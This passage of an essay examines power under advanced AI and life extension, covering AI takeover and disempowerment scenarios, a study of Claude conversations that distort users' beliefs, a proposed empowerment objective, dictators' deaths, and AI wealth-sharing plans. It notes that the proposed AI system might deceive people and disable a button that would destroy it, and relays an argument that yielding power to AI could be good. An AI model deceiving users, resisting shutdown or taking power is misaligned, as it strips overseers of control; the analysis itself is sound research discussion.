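But Davidson's argument works best when people can check the results and take the decision back. People can see whether a hospital keeps its patients alive. They would find it much harder to see whether an AI system has chosen the right balance between economic growth, privacy and wild rivers, because they disagree about what that balance is. Sen thought people use public discussion to work out what they value, as well as to tell rulers about it. An AI system that simply acted on people's present wishes would skip that step. The comparison with a ten-year-old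 also leaves out that the child will one day take over the decisions.

### When AI power takes power from people

People don't necessarily lose power just because AI systems can do more. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may gain wealth and influence, while patients gain years of life. Her power to do things has grown without reducing anyone else's.

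Bales describes three ways people could lose power. In his analysis, he assumes that AI systems acquire great power and don't care about human flourishing.

| Kind of disempowerment | What happens to people | What would make it likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | AI systems control armies and economies, and nothing makes them respect people's interests |
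| Incapacitation | They can't build good everyday lives | AI systems have open-ended goals and take nearly all resources, or repress people to remove even small threats |
| Disenfranchisement | They lose influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems have large, long-term goals and use their power to shape society |

It would be fairly easy for AI systems to dominate people in Pettit's sense, which requires only the ability to interfere with them. Bales thinks it is less certain that the systems would use that ability. To do so, they would have to be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that human workers were useless to them and human resistance posed no threat. Force would also have to serve them better than trade. If people could fight back with AI systems of their own, for example, paying people might be safer than threatening them.

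AI systems with very ambitious goals could also ruin people's lives by taking nearly all the land and energy, without controlling anyone. But a system that only had to advise on one share trade within the next minute would have no reason to take over a country. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on strong, still speculative assumptions.

These losses can occur separately. The system dominates the 150-year-old woman and she has no influence over civilisation, but she can still build a pleasant everyday life. Bales also considers a future much like the one Nesov expects, in which people govern Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether that should count as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad that future would be.

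### Would peaceful succession be a loss?

In a forum comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, and few people regret that the aristocracy did. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which people and AI systems share power and both benefit. On this view, people who insist on ruling forever resemble aristocrats who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution to keep their rank. People might instead think of AI systems as they think of their children, who will also inherit the world.

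The comparison depends on whether AI systems have experiences and interests that matter morally. If they don't, people would be giving control of the future to something that can't enjoy it. If they do, permanent human rule over them could be a kind of domination, and Pettit's argument would apply to it as well as to AI rule over people.

However, the decline of the aristocracy was good largely because the people it had ruled gained rights. Former aristocrats kept the same legal protections as everyone else and could vote. A future with advanced AI would resemble this if people and AI systems could each challenge the other's decisions, but not if people merely lived on what AI systems gave them.

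Bales adds that once a large society of AI systems with moral status existed, it might be fair for them to have more influence than people, because there would be more of them. But that doesn't mean people should want to create such a society. Similarly, parents have duties to the children they have, but those duties don't oblige anyone to have as many children as possible.

### Meaning without necessary work

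In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. Besides losing their jobs, they would have no practical need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if they could download knowledge. A machine might even be a more patient parent than they are. Bostrom worries that much of what people do, including their leisure, would then seem pointless.

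He still thinks life could be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, like a mountaineer who climbs a peak that a helicopter could reach. Some purposes would remain without anyone inventing them, because they depend on who does the work. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a machine can't write it for you. Traditions and promises can give people similar reasons to act.

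Bostrom mostly sets aside the politics of getting to such a world and assumes that things have gone well, but his answer still bears on self-government. If people value governing themselves as an end, AI can't do it for them, just as a helicopter can't climb a mountain for a mountaineer. Politics could then be one of the few important activities that automation didn't make pointless. But citizens who governed themselves could make worse decisions than a machine would, and they would have to value self-government enough to accept some of those mistakes.

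### Does having control help people live longer?

The most famous evidence that control is good for health comes from an experiment in a Connecticut nursing home, which the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported in 1976. The home's administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, pick a plant to look after, and choose which night to watch a film. He told 44 residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for their happiness. The nurses watered their plants, and the staff told them which night they would see the film.

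Three weeks later, the nurses' and residents' ratings suggested that 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second, although the researchers had complete ratings for only some residents. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the other 44 (30%).

Rodin and Langer first reported the difference in deaths as statistically significant, but in 1978 they published a correction. They had miscalculated the test, and the result fell short of the usual standard. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Even that figure is valid only if the residents' outcomes were independent, but everyone on a floor got the same talk and the same nurses. Better nurses or a milder winter flu on one floor could also have led to fewer deaths there. The experiment gives some reason to think that control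 improves mood and activity, but it can't show that control halves the death rate.

Another study from the period suggests that losing control may do harm. Over two months, the psychologist Richard Schulz had students visit some of the 40 nursing-home residents in the study. Some residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, and others knew the schedule in advance. Both groups did better than residents whose visitors came unpredictably or not at all. After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the residents who had benefited declined, while the others stayed about the same. The groups had only about ten people each, so the finding is tentative.

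Both studies concern small personal choices. A kind master could easily let everyone choose their own plant and film night, and people might then get most of whatever health benefit such choices bring. The studies therefore support letting people keep control over their daily lives, but they don't show whether people would live longer or be happier if humanity also kept control of its future.

### What people already hand over to AI

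In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study how people use AI to make personal decisions. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Relying on a machine didn't count in itself, since someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still live as she wants.

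One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software.

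Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said, "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw only single conversations and people may not come back to report their regrets.

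In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower when people had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

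The study can't show what would happen if AI held political power, since these people could close the chat and ask someone else. But it gives a reason to doubt that people would notice a loss of agency and complain. Pettit's eyeball test depends on people usually knowing when someone dominates them. If people like the advice that misleads them, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they are still in charge.

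### Measuring the power people have left

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making human power the AI system's goal. They measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve if she wanted to. The AI system needs a model of the world and of how people behave when they pursue various goals, but it doesn't need to know which goals a person actually has.

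For each possible goal, the system estimates C, the chance that the person would achieve it, with a deduction for delay. It then combines these chances into a measure of her power, I:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Power is measured in bits. A person who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, because 2³ is 8, and each doubling of the number of goals adds another bit. Squaring the chance of achieving each goal gives extra weight to reliable options. Four goals with a 50% chance each count only as much as one certain goal, since 4 × 0.5² = 1.

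The next step combines everyone's power into one score, P:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

I₁ and I₂ are the first and second person's power, and ξ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. The table shows the result when ξ is 1.

| First person | Second person | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits (8 goals) | 3 bits (8 goals) | 2 |
| 6 bits (64 goals) | 0 bits (1 goal) | −0.02 |
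| Unlimited | 0 bits (1 goal) | 0 |

The two people have 6 bits between them in each of the first two rows, but the equal split scores much higher. In the last row, even unlimited power for one person can't make up for the other's lack of choice. With larger populations, ξ has to be higher to give this protection. If eight billion other people also start with one bit, ξ would have to be about 33 to ensure that taking away one person's last bit of choice never raises the score, however much power the others gain.

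Finally, the system adds up these scores over time, giving extra weight to periods when people have little power and to uncertain outcomes. It usually picks actions that score well, but not always the highest-scoring one, because its measure of power could be wrong.

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a system would behave in simple situations. It would avoid offering so many options that people made poor choices. If a person gave the wrong order 10% of the time, it might ask her to confirm once before doing something irreversible. It would usually split money equally between two people. But it might deceive people about each other's behaviour if that helped them cooperate, and it could become more powerful than the people it was helping.

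The system would usually let a person pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because she would permanently lose its help. Sparrow worries about this kind of power. The measure is based on what people can achieve given how the system is expected to behave, so a kindly master who never interfered could get a high score. This is closer to Sen's idea of effective freedom than to Pettit's idea of freedom from domination. A designer could also require that people always be able to remove the system, though it could then give them less help.

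Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only simplified models, most of them with one person and one AI system. They plan to develop ways to estimate these measures in larger environments, and they call on independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

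## Would much longer lives concentrate power?

When people die, their heirs divide their money and someone else takes over their position. Life extension, meaning medicine that slows or reverses ageing, would delay both. It could make wealth much more concentrated, although a fairly small yearly tax might undo most of that. The effect on governments is harder to predict, because dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. A treatment that people had to keep taking would add another danger, because its supplier could threaten to withhold it.

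### Fortunes that stay with one owner

A million dollars growing at 5% a year becomes about $19 million in 60 years and $1.5 billion in 150. If instead each owner dies after 30 years and leaves the money to two heirs, 32 people share the fortune after 150 years, with about $47 million each. The family is just as rich either way, but one person with $1.5 billion can decide alone to buy a newspaper or finance a political party, while 32 heirs would have to agree to pool their money.

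The example leaves out spending, tax and the possibility of lower returns. All of them slow the growth, and over 150 years a small difference in the growth rate matters enormously:

| Yearly growth after tax and spending | One owner after 60 years | One owner after 150 years | Each of 32 heirs after 150 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $19 million | $1.5 billion | $47 million |
| 3% | $5.9 million | $84 million | $2.6 million |
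| 2% | $3.3 million | $19 million | $0.6 million |

Inheritance tax would widen the gap between the long-lived owner and the heirs, because an owner who stayed alive would never pay it. A 40% tax at each death would reduce the heirs' $47 million to less than $4 million each.

How much power a fortune brings also depends on how much everyone else has. Charles Jones, in *Pareto and Piketty*, links the share of the very rich to how long their wealth has had to grow. As Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* explains, fortunes grow exponentially, but for different lengths of time. Most people die before theirs has grown for long, and the few who live longest end up far ahead. Lecture notes from Queen's University (2015) give a simple version of the model:

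η = (r − g − τ − α) / (n + d)

The top line is how much faster a fortune grows than the economy. It equals the return on wealth (r) minus economic growth per person (g), a yearly wealth tax (τ) and the share of wealth that owners spend each year (α). The bottom line is the birth rate, which equals population growth (n) plus the death rate (d). The result, η, measures inequality. The richest 1% own 0.01^(1 − η) of all wealth, so their share rises steeply as η approaches 1.

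Suppose fortunes grow 1% a year faster than the economy and the population is stable. If people hold their wealth for 40 years on average, the death rate is 2.5% a year, η is 0.4, and the richest 1% own about 6% of all wealth. If they hold it for 80 years, η doubles to 0.8 and the richest 1% own about 40%. If they hold it for Bostrom's 1,400 years, η is far above 1, and the richest 1%'s share would keep rising until returns fell.

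The model probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone in it starts life equal, so a person's lead disappears when they die, whereas real heirs often keep much of it. The model also assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age, which is false today but would be nearly true of people who had stopped ageing.

The same formula suggests that a small wealth tax could offset the effect of longer lives. A tax of 0.5% a year would bring the share of the richest 1% in the 80-year case back down to 6%. Even if people lived for 1,400 years, a tax of just under 1% would be enough, because it only has to remove the extra growth. However, Albrecht's warning that people save less when governments tax capital also applies here, and the tax would have to stay in place for centuries against the wishes of the people paying it.

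### What happens when rulers die

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures, since new generations eventually replace the old. Good evidence on what happens when rulers die only partly supports this claim.

*Do Leaders Matter?*, by the economists Jones and Olken (2005), covers national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. It compares economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. It leaves out assassinations, which may happen because a country is already in trouble. The timing of a heart attack or plane crash is more or less random, so if growth changes more than usual afterwards, the change of leader is probably the reason.

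Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after autocrats died. Their estimates imply that a country whose autocrat is better than about five in six others grows roughly two percentage points a year faster than it would under an average one. The effect was strongest where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature. They found no detectable effect after the deaths of democratic leaders, though the sample is small enough that they could have missed one.

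But growth was about as likely to slow as to speed up, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after he died, but slowdowns after other leaders' deaths roughly cancelled out gains like this. The leader's age and time in office didn't predict the direction of the change. If rulers generally became worse for the economy as they aged, growth should have risen after the oldest and longest-serving ones died.

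So when a ruler dies, the next one may be better or worse. The chance of a better one can still be valuable, because a very bad ruler does more damage the longer he stays. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year during Samora Machel's eleven-year rule, enough to cut income by more than half. A civil war and the flight of most Portuguese settlers contributed to the decline, but the economy began growing again after Machel died. If rulers lived for centuries, a country with a bad one might have to wait that long for a successor.

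People who hope for a dictator's death usually want freedom, not just growth, but they seldom get it. In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude that a death in office, unlike most leadership changes, doesn't create an opening for a new regime. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 (*What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Good Authority). The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. Only 30% of the regimes that fell within a year gave way to democracies, so about 4% of the deaths led to democracy that quickly.

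When autocrats left office in other ways, only 43% of regimes lasted another year. This comparison is a little misleading, because coups and revolts happen when people already want to get rid of the regime. A dictator who dies of natural causes leaves behind officials who chose to support him and want to keep their jobs. After Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed to his prime minister, even though the constitution gave it to the chairman of the senate.

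These findings weaken the claim that death ends tyranny, but death does remove the tyrant, and often nothing else does. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examined 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years and concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office, as did half of those aged 65 or over. Protests removed 20% of the long-ruling personal dictators, and coups removed fewer. The longer a dictator has ruled, the less likely his inner circle is to overthrow him.

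Medicine that stopped ageing would therefore remove the most common way that such rulers leave power, but not the others. A dictator with, say, a 2% chance each year of a coup, a revolt or a fatal accident ending their rule would last another 50 years on average, and would have about a 13% chance of lasting another century.

People could be worse off if a ruler lives longer, even if the regime would have survived the ruler's death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader goes, especially one who ruled for 20 years or more. They also found that democracy followed 24% of leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, compared with 48% of those who had ruled for less. One explanation is that long-serving autocrats have time to weaken courts, parties and civic groups. Another is that dictators last longest in countries where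 democracy was already unlikely, in which case shorter lives would not help much.

Death is also only one source of political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list it alongside foreign intervention and technological or social changes that favour new values. Advanced AI might weaken several of these even if human lifespans stayed the same. Forethought describes an AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, with stored copies of the original AGI used to check that later versions have not drifted. It compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about what their constitution meant. Preventing life extension would not stop an AGI from preserving a constitution in this way.

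### Does science need funerals?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared these researchers' small subfields, about 3,000 in total, with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading figures had survived.

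After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. These newcomers, mostly from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had probably stayed away because they didn't want to challenge such an eminent figure. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, but fewer newcomers arrived when the star's old collaborators were in a position to limit access to funding or publication.

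This is better evidence for a benefit from turnover than anything in the research on dictators, but it doesn't show that science gains overall when a leading researcher dies. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from their counts, so their results don't account for the work the star would have gone on to do. Some newcomers might also have written equally good papers had they stayed in their previous fields. The results may not apply to subjects such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge.

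Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025), in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, reply to Planck that science and society change faster now than in earlier centuries, although people live much longer. This shows that longer lives and rapid change can coexist, but longer lives could still slow change, because having far more scientists and far better instruments may be making up for it. More usefully, they suggest that universities could change the tenure system, which lets professors keep their posts for decades. A 200-year-old biologist who had to give up her laboratory every 30 years might start again in a field where nobody was afraid to contradict her.

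### A treatment that someone can withhold

A company that sold a one-time cure for ageing could charge a very high price, but it would have no further hold over patients once they were cured. If patients needed treatment every year, the supplier could raise the price or add conditions each time. People who depend on HIV drugs already face a similar risk.

No such treatment for ageing exists, so nobody knows which kind would come first. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) expects modest success in slowing ageing to lead to much larger advances. If he is right, even people who had received a permanent treatment would keep needing better ones, so they would still depend on whoever controlled the new treatments.

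The supplier's power would depend heavily on what happened when someone stopped treatment. Imagine a woman of 150 with the body of a 25-year-old. If she began to age normally, she would have 50 or 60 years to find another supplier or help elect a different government. If her body quickly caught up with her real age, she might have only weeks. The time between doses would matter for a similar reason. If people needed a dose every 20 years and elections came every four, voters could replace their government several times before anyone needed another dose, whereas with monthly injections they couldn't replace it before the next one was due.

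Having several suppliers would help if they were independent. If three companies each had a 1% chance of cutting a patient off in a given year, the chance that all three did so would be one in a million. But a government that could give orders to all three would remove almost all of that protection.

Some rulers are already interested in living longer. In September 2025, a live microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin that people could soon live to 150, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). Pattillo (2025) quotes Putin's prediction of "constant transplants of human organs" and notes that both men were 72. Replacing organs is unlikely to work, because ageing affects the whole body. But an effective treatment that people had to repeat would be useful to a dictator, because he could decide which officials and generals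 received it.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when long-serving rulers were forced out, senior members of the regime had usually already begun to desert them. An official who deserts today may lose his house and his income. If deserting also meant losing the treatment that kept him alive, he would have much more reason to stay loyal. But an ambitious minister can currently wait for an old ruler to die. If the ruler wasn't going to die, the minister might plot against him instead. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

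### Would longer lives make people more responsible?

People who expect to be alive in 300 years have a selfish reason to care what the world will be like then. Ringel and colleagues point out that the longest-lived societies already take the most care to live sustainably, and suggest that their members may take a longer view. But those societies also tend to be rich, and can more easily afford clean energy. Expecting to live to 84 instead of 74 is also a much smaller change than expecting to live for centuries.

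Some economists similarly argue that an autocrat who expects to rule for decades has more reason to build up the economy than one who expects to flee next year. Jones and Olken cite research in which property and contract rights improved the longer an autocrat had been in power. Their own data support neither this argument nor the opposite view that long rule ruins economies, since a leader's time in office made no difference to what happened to growth after the leader died. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades might also invest in surveillance.

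### Is concentration a reason to oppose life extension?

Not all opponents of life extension worry about power. The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks that knowing we will die helps give life its meaning. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes him urging people to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". His objection applies even if everyone gets a very long life and nobody abuses it. Bostrom's "full cup" view is milder, holding only that years beyond a normal lifespan add little.

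The philosopher John Harris takes the opposite position. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes his argument that saving a life and delaying a death are the same thing, so a duty to do one is a duty to do the other, at any age. If the world became too crowded, he would prefer to limit births. This might solve overcrowding, but it would make the concentration of power worse. In the wealth model above, inequality depends on the birth rate, and fewer births would mean fewer newcomers to compete with established owners, officials and professors.

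The same article describes a survey of 198 British people, 69% of whom preferred a world of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The preference for longer lives over more people began to reverse at around 150 years. The survey didn't ask about power, but it suggests that many people who want longer lives don't want them to grow without limit at the expense of new people.

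Some people take a position between Kass and Harris and favour life extension if the benefits are shared. They can point out that lifespans are already unequal. Baars (2024) reports in *Age, Aging, and Social Justice* that even in the Netherlands, people with low incomes and little education live eight years less than better-off people. *Healthcare Priorities* discusses the work of the philosopher Christine Overall, who rejects the idea that all older people have had their fair share of life, because racism, sexism and other injustices have kept many of them from enjoying the years they had. A cleaner who has worked since she was 15 may gain more from another 50 healthy years than the owner of the building she cleans.

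She might not get them. *Aging reimagined* reports that affluent people already have privileged access to ways to live longer, and warns of a "biologically privileged class". Ringel and colleagues expect treatments for ageing to be easier to share than most medicine, because preventing illness early usually costs less than treating advanced cancer or organ failure. Their examples are good sleep and a network of friends, which are free. But these don't add centuries to anyone's life, and a treatment that did might be expensive for a long time.

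Ringel and colleagues would use term limits to address any concentration of political power rather than give up on longer lives. Term limits work better than their reputation suggests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite a study by Kristin McKie of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed, so the limits held in roughly five cases out of six. But of thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, twelve stayed for at least another decade or died in office. A president with centuries ahead of him would also have more to gain from breaking the rule.

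Blocking the treatment would do far more harm than limiting terms or taxing wealth. As *Tragedy and delight* points out, slowing ageing would extend lives and greatly reduce illness at any given age. A country that blocked the treatment so that its dictators and billionaires would die sooner would also deny its other citizens relief from dementia and heart disease, and the dictators and billionaires could probably get the treatment somewhere else.

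The philosopher John K. Davis would let people who can afford life extension have it immediately, and would tax them to help pay for everyone else's. He doesn't think they should have to wait until everyone can have it, or until the world has met its more urgent needs. In a review of Davis's *New Methuselahs*, Nicholas Agar doubts that a modest tax on rejuvenated billionaires would raise enough if the first treatments were very expensive. Agar accepts that rich people may spend their own money on life-extension research, just as they may spend it on a fleet of Porsches, but thinks they could do more good with it.

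Agar also defends people who would refuse the treatment because they value an ordinary human life. Davis regards refusal as a kind of suicide, while Agar compares it to climbing Everest, which can be reasonable despite the danger. Both treat refusal mainly as a choice about one's own life, but people who refused would also give up influence if they died at 85 while their neighbours went on accumulating money and experience for centuries. To keep the choice free, a society would need limits on wealth and office that protected those who refused.

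## Which plans would share the gains, and would they give people a say?

AI companies and politicians have proposed several ways to share AI wealth with the public. A US Senate bill proposes the largest public stake, which could pay every American about $1,000 a year. The bill would also give public officials a large share of the votes in AI companies, but it is unlikely to become law. The companies' own plans are much smaller and would give recipients no control over the companies. None of the plans yet guarantees anything to people outside the United States.

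| Plan | How much it would move | Who would get it | Who could end it | Recipients' say over AI companies | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause | Nothing until a company's yearly profit passes about $120 billion | Potentially everyone | A company strong enough to defy the courts | None | No leading AI company has announced signing one |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion in shares | Whoever the fund chooses | Anthropic | None | Anthropic has assigned the shares |
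| OpenAI's proposed stake | $43 billion to $63 billion in shares | Americans | Congress | Little or none | Press reports of early talks in July |
| Sanders's bill | About $7 trillion in shares | Americans | Congress | Indirect, through a commission | Introduced in June, unlikely to pass |
| US basic income of $1,000 a month | $4.1 trillion a year | Americans | Congress | None | No national programme |
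| UN fund for AI | $3 billion | Developing countries | Donors | None | The UN is seeking the money |

The sums below assume 342 million people in the US and 8.3 billion in the world.

### A promise made before the profits arrive

The windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*. They argued that companies would find the promise easiest to make early, while each doubts it will ever have to pay.

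The clause measures a company's profit against world output, which is now about $120 trillion a year. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on yearly profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profit above that.

Payments would therefore start at a yearly profit of about $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A year at that rate would bring in $67 billion, so Anthropic would owe nothing even if all of it were profit. A company with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth. At $10 trillion, it would owe $213 per person.

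A signed contract is harder to escape than a voluntary donation, because a court can enforce it. But a company could reduce its reported profit by spending everything on expansion, or move its best technology to a business that never signed. A company that earned a tenth of the world's income might also be powerful enough to ignore a court.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint the company's board. It planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks.

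The public may gain or lose from the exchange. A 26% stake has value even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The old promise would have paid out only after extreme success, but it would then have paid much more. OpenAI changed the terms before any payment fell due. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, which gave outsiders some influence, but the people who might have received the money had no vote.

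### Five per cent of Anthropic

Anthropic announced its plan on 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly. Anthropic gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The shares can't be used for lobbying or political donations.

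The fund holds 846.8 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which were worth $70 billion at the offer price of $83. When the stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, they were briefly worth $94 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the close of trading the next day, the price was $88.91 and the shares were worth $75 billion. A charity that had planned around the opening price would have had to cut its plans by a fifth within two days.

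At these prices, the whole company is worth roughly $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and five per cent of it is worth $75 billion to $100 billion. If the fund divided that equally, each person on Earth would get a single payment of about $9 to $12, too little to make a noticeable difference.

The same money could do a great deal of good if it were spent on a few cheap, effective things. If the fund gave away 4% of $75 billion each year, that would be $3 billion. A year of generic HIV drugs costs less than $45 per person, so drugs for all 40.8 million people with HIV would cost at most about $1.8 billion a year, although clinics and staff would add to that. The fund is too small to replace lost wages on a large scale, but it is big enough to save many lives if its managers choose well.

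The fund could also grow. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If each addition requires another 50% rise from the previous step, a tenfold increase in value would bring five additions and a total stake of 15%. With the company valued at $15 trillion, that stake would be worth about $270 for each person on Earth. But only the first 5% is a commitment, because the board can decline to add more.

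The fund and separate pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees would together total roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At $83 a share, the founders' gifts would be worth about $112 billion, more than the fund. The founders would decide which causes received the money.

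It is uncertain how firmly the fund binds Anthropic. A US charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes, even if its founders change their minds. Anthropic instead set up the fund as a company it wholly owns, so that it could switch between kinds of giving. This makes direct payments to people easier, but it also leaves Anthropic in control of what it donated. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support.

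### How Anthropic separates income from control

In an ordinary company, each share brings both a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic has divided these between five classes of stock, which it describes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits? | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
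| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anyone who bought every Class A share would still have fewer votes than the founders. According to the filing, public investors will usually be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote. If most founders can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide the result. The founders lose their special voting power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, a founder could give away nearly all their income from Anthropic and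 keep their part of the vote.

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust's existing members choose new ones for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them.

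One argument for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders might vote for whatever raises the share price, even if it is dangerous, while trustees with no financial stake could slow the company down without losing money themselves. Most people in the world also own no shares, so a shareholder vote wouldn't represent the public. But the public can't remove the founders or the trustees either. Good decisions therefore depend on the founders' and trustees' judgement and goodwill, which is the kind of dependence that Pettit calls domination.

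The Public Benefit Fund's shares are Class N, so they provide income but no votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4% on the same terms. But those companies also have contracts that give them other rights, as Zinner points out, while a laid-off worker who received a payment from the fund would have no such rights.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay no dividends, so the fund may also have to sell shares to raise money. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when an unrelated investor buys it, so a sale would pay the worker and give the vote to the investor.

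### A small stake for every American

OpenAI has proposed giving a stake in itself to the US government instead of a company fund. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that it had offered 5%. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also suggested that every leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a national fund modelled on Alaska's, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

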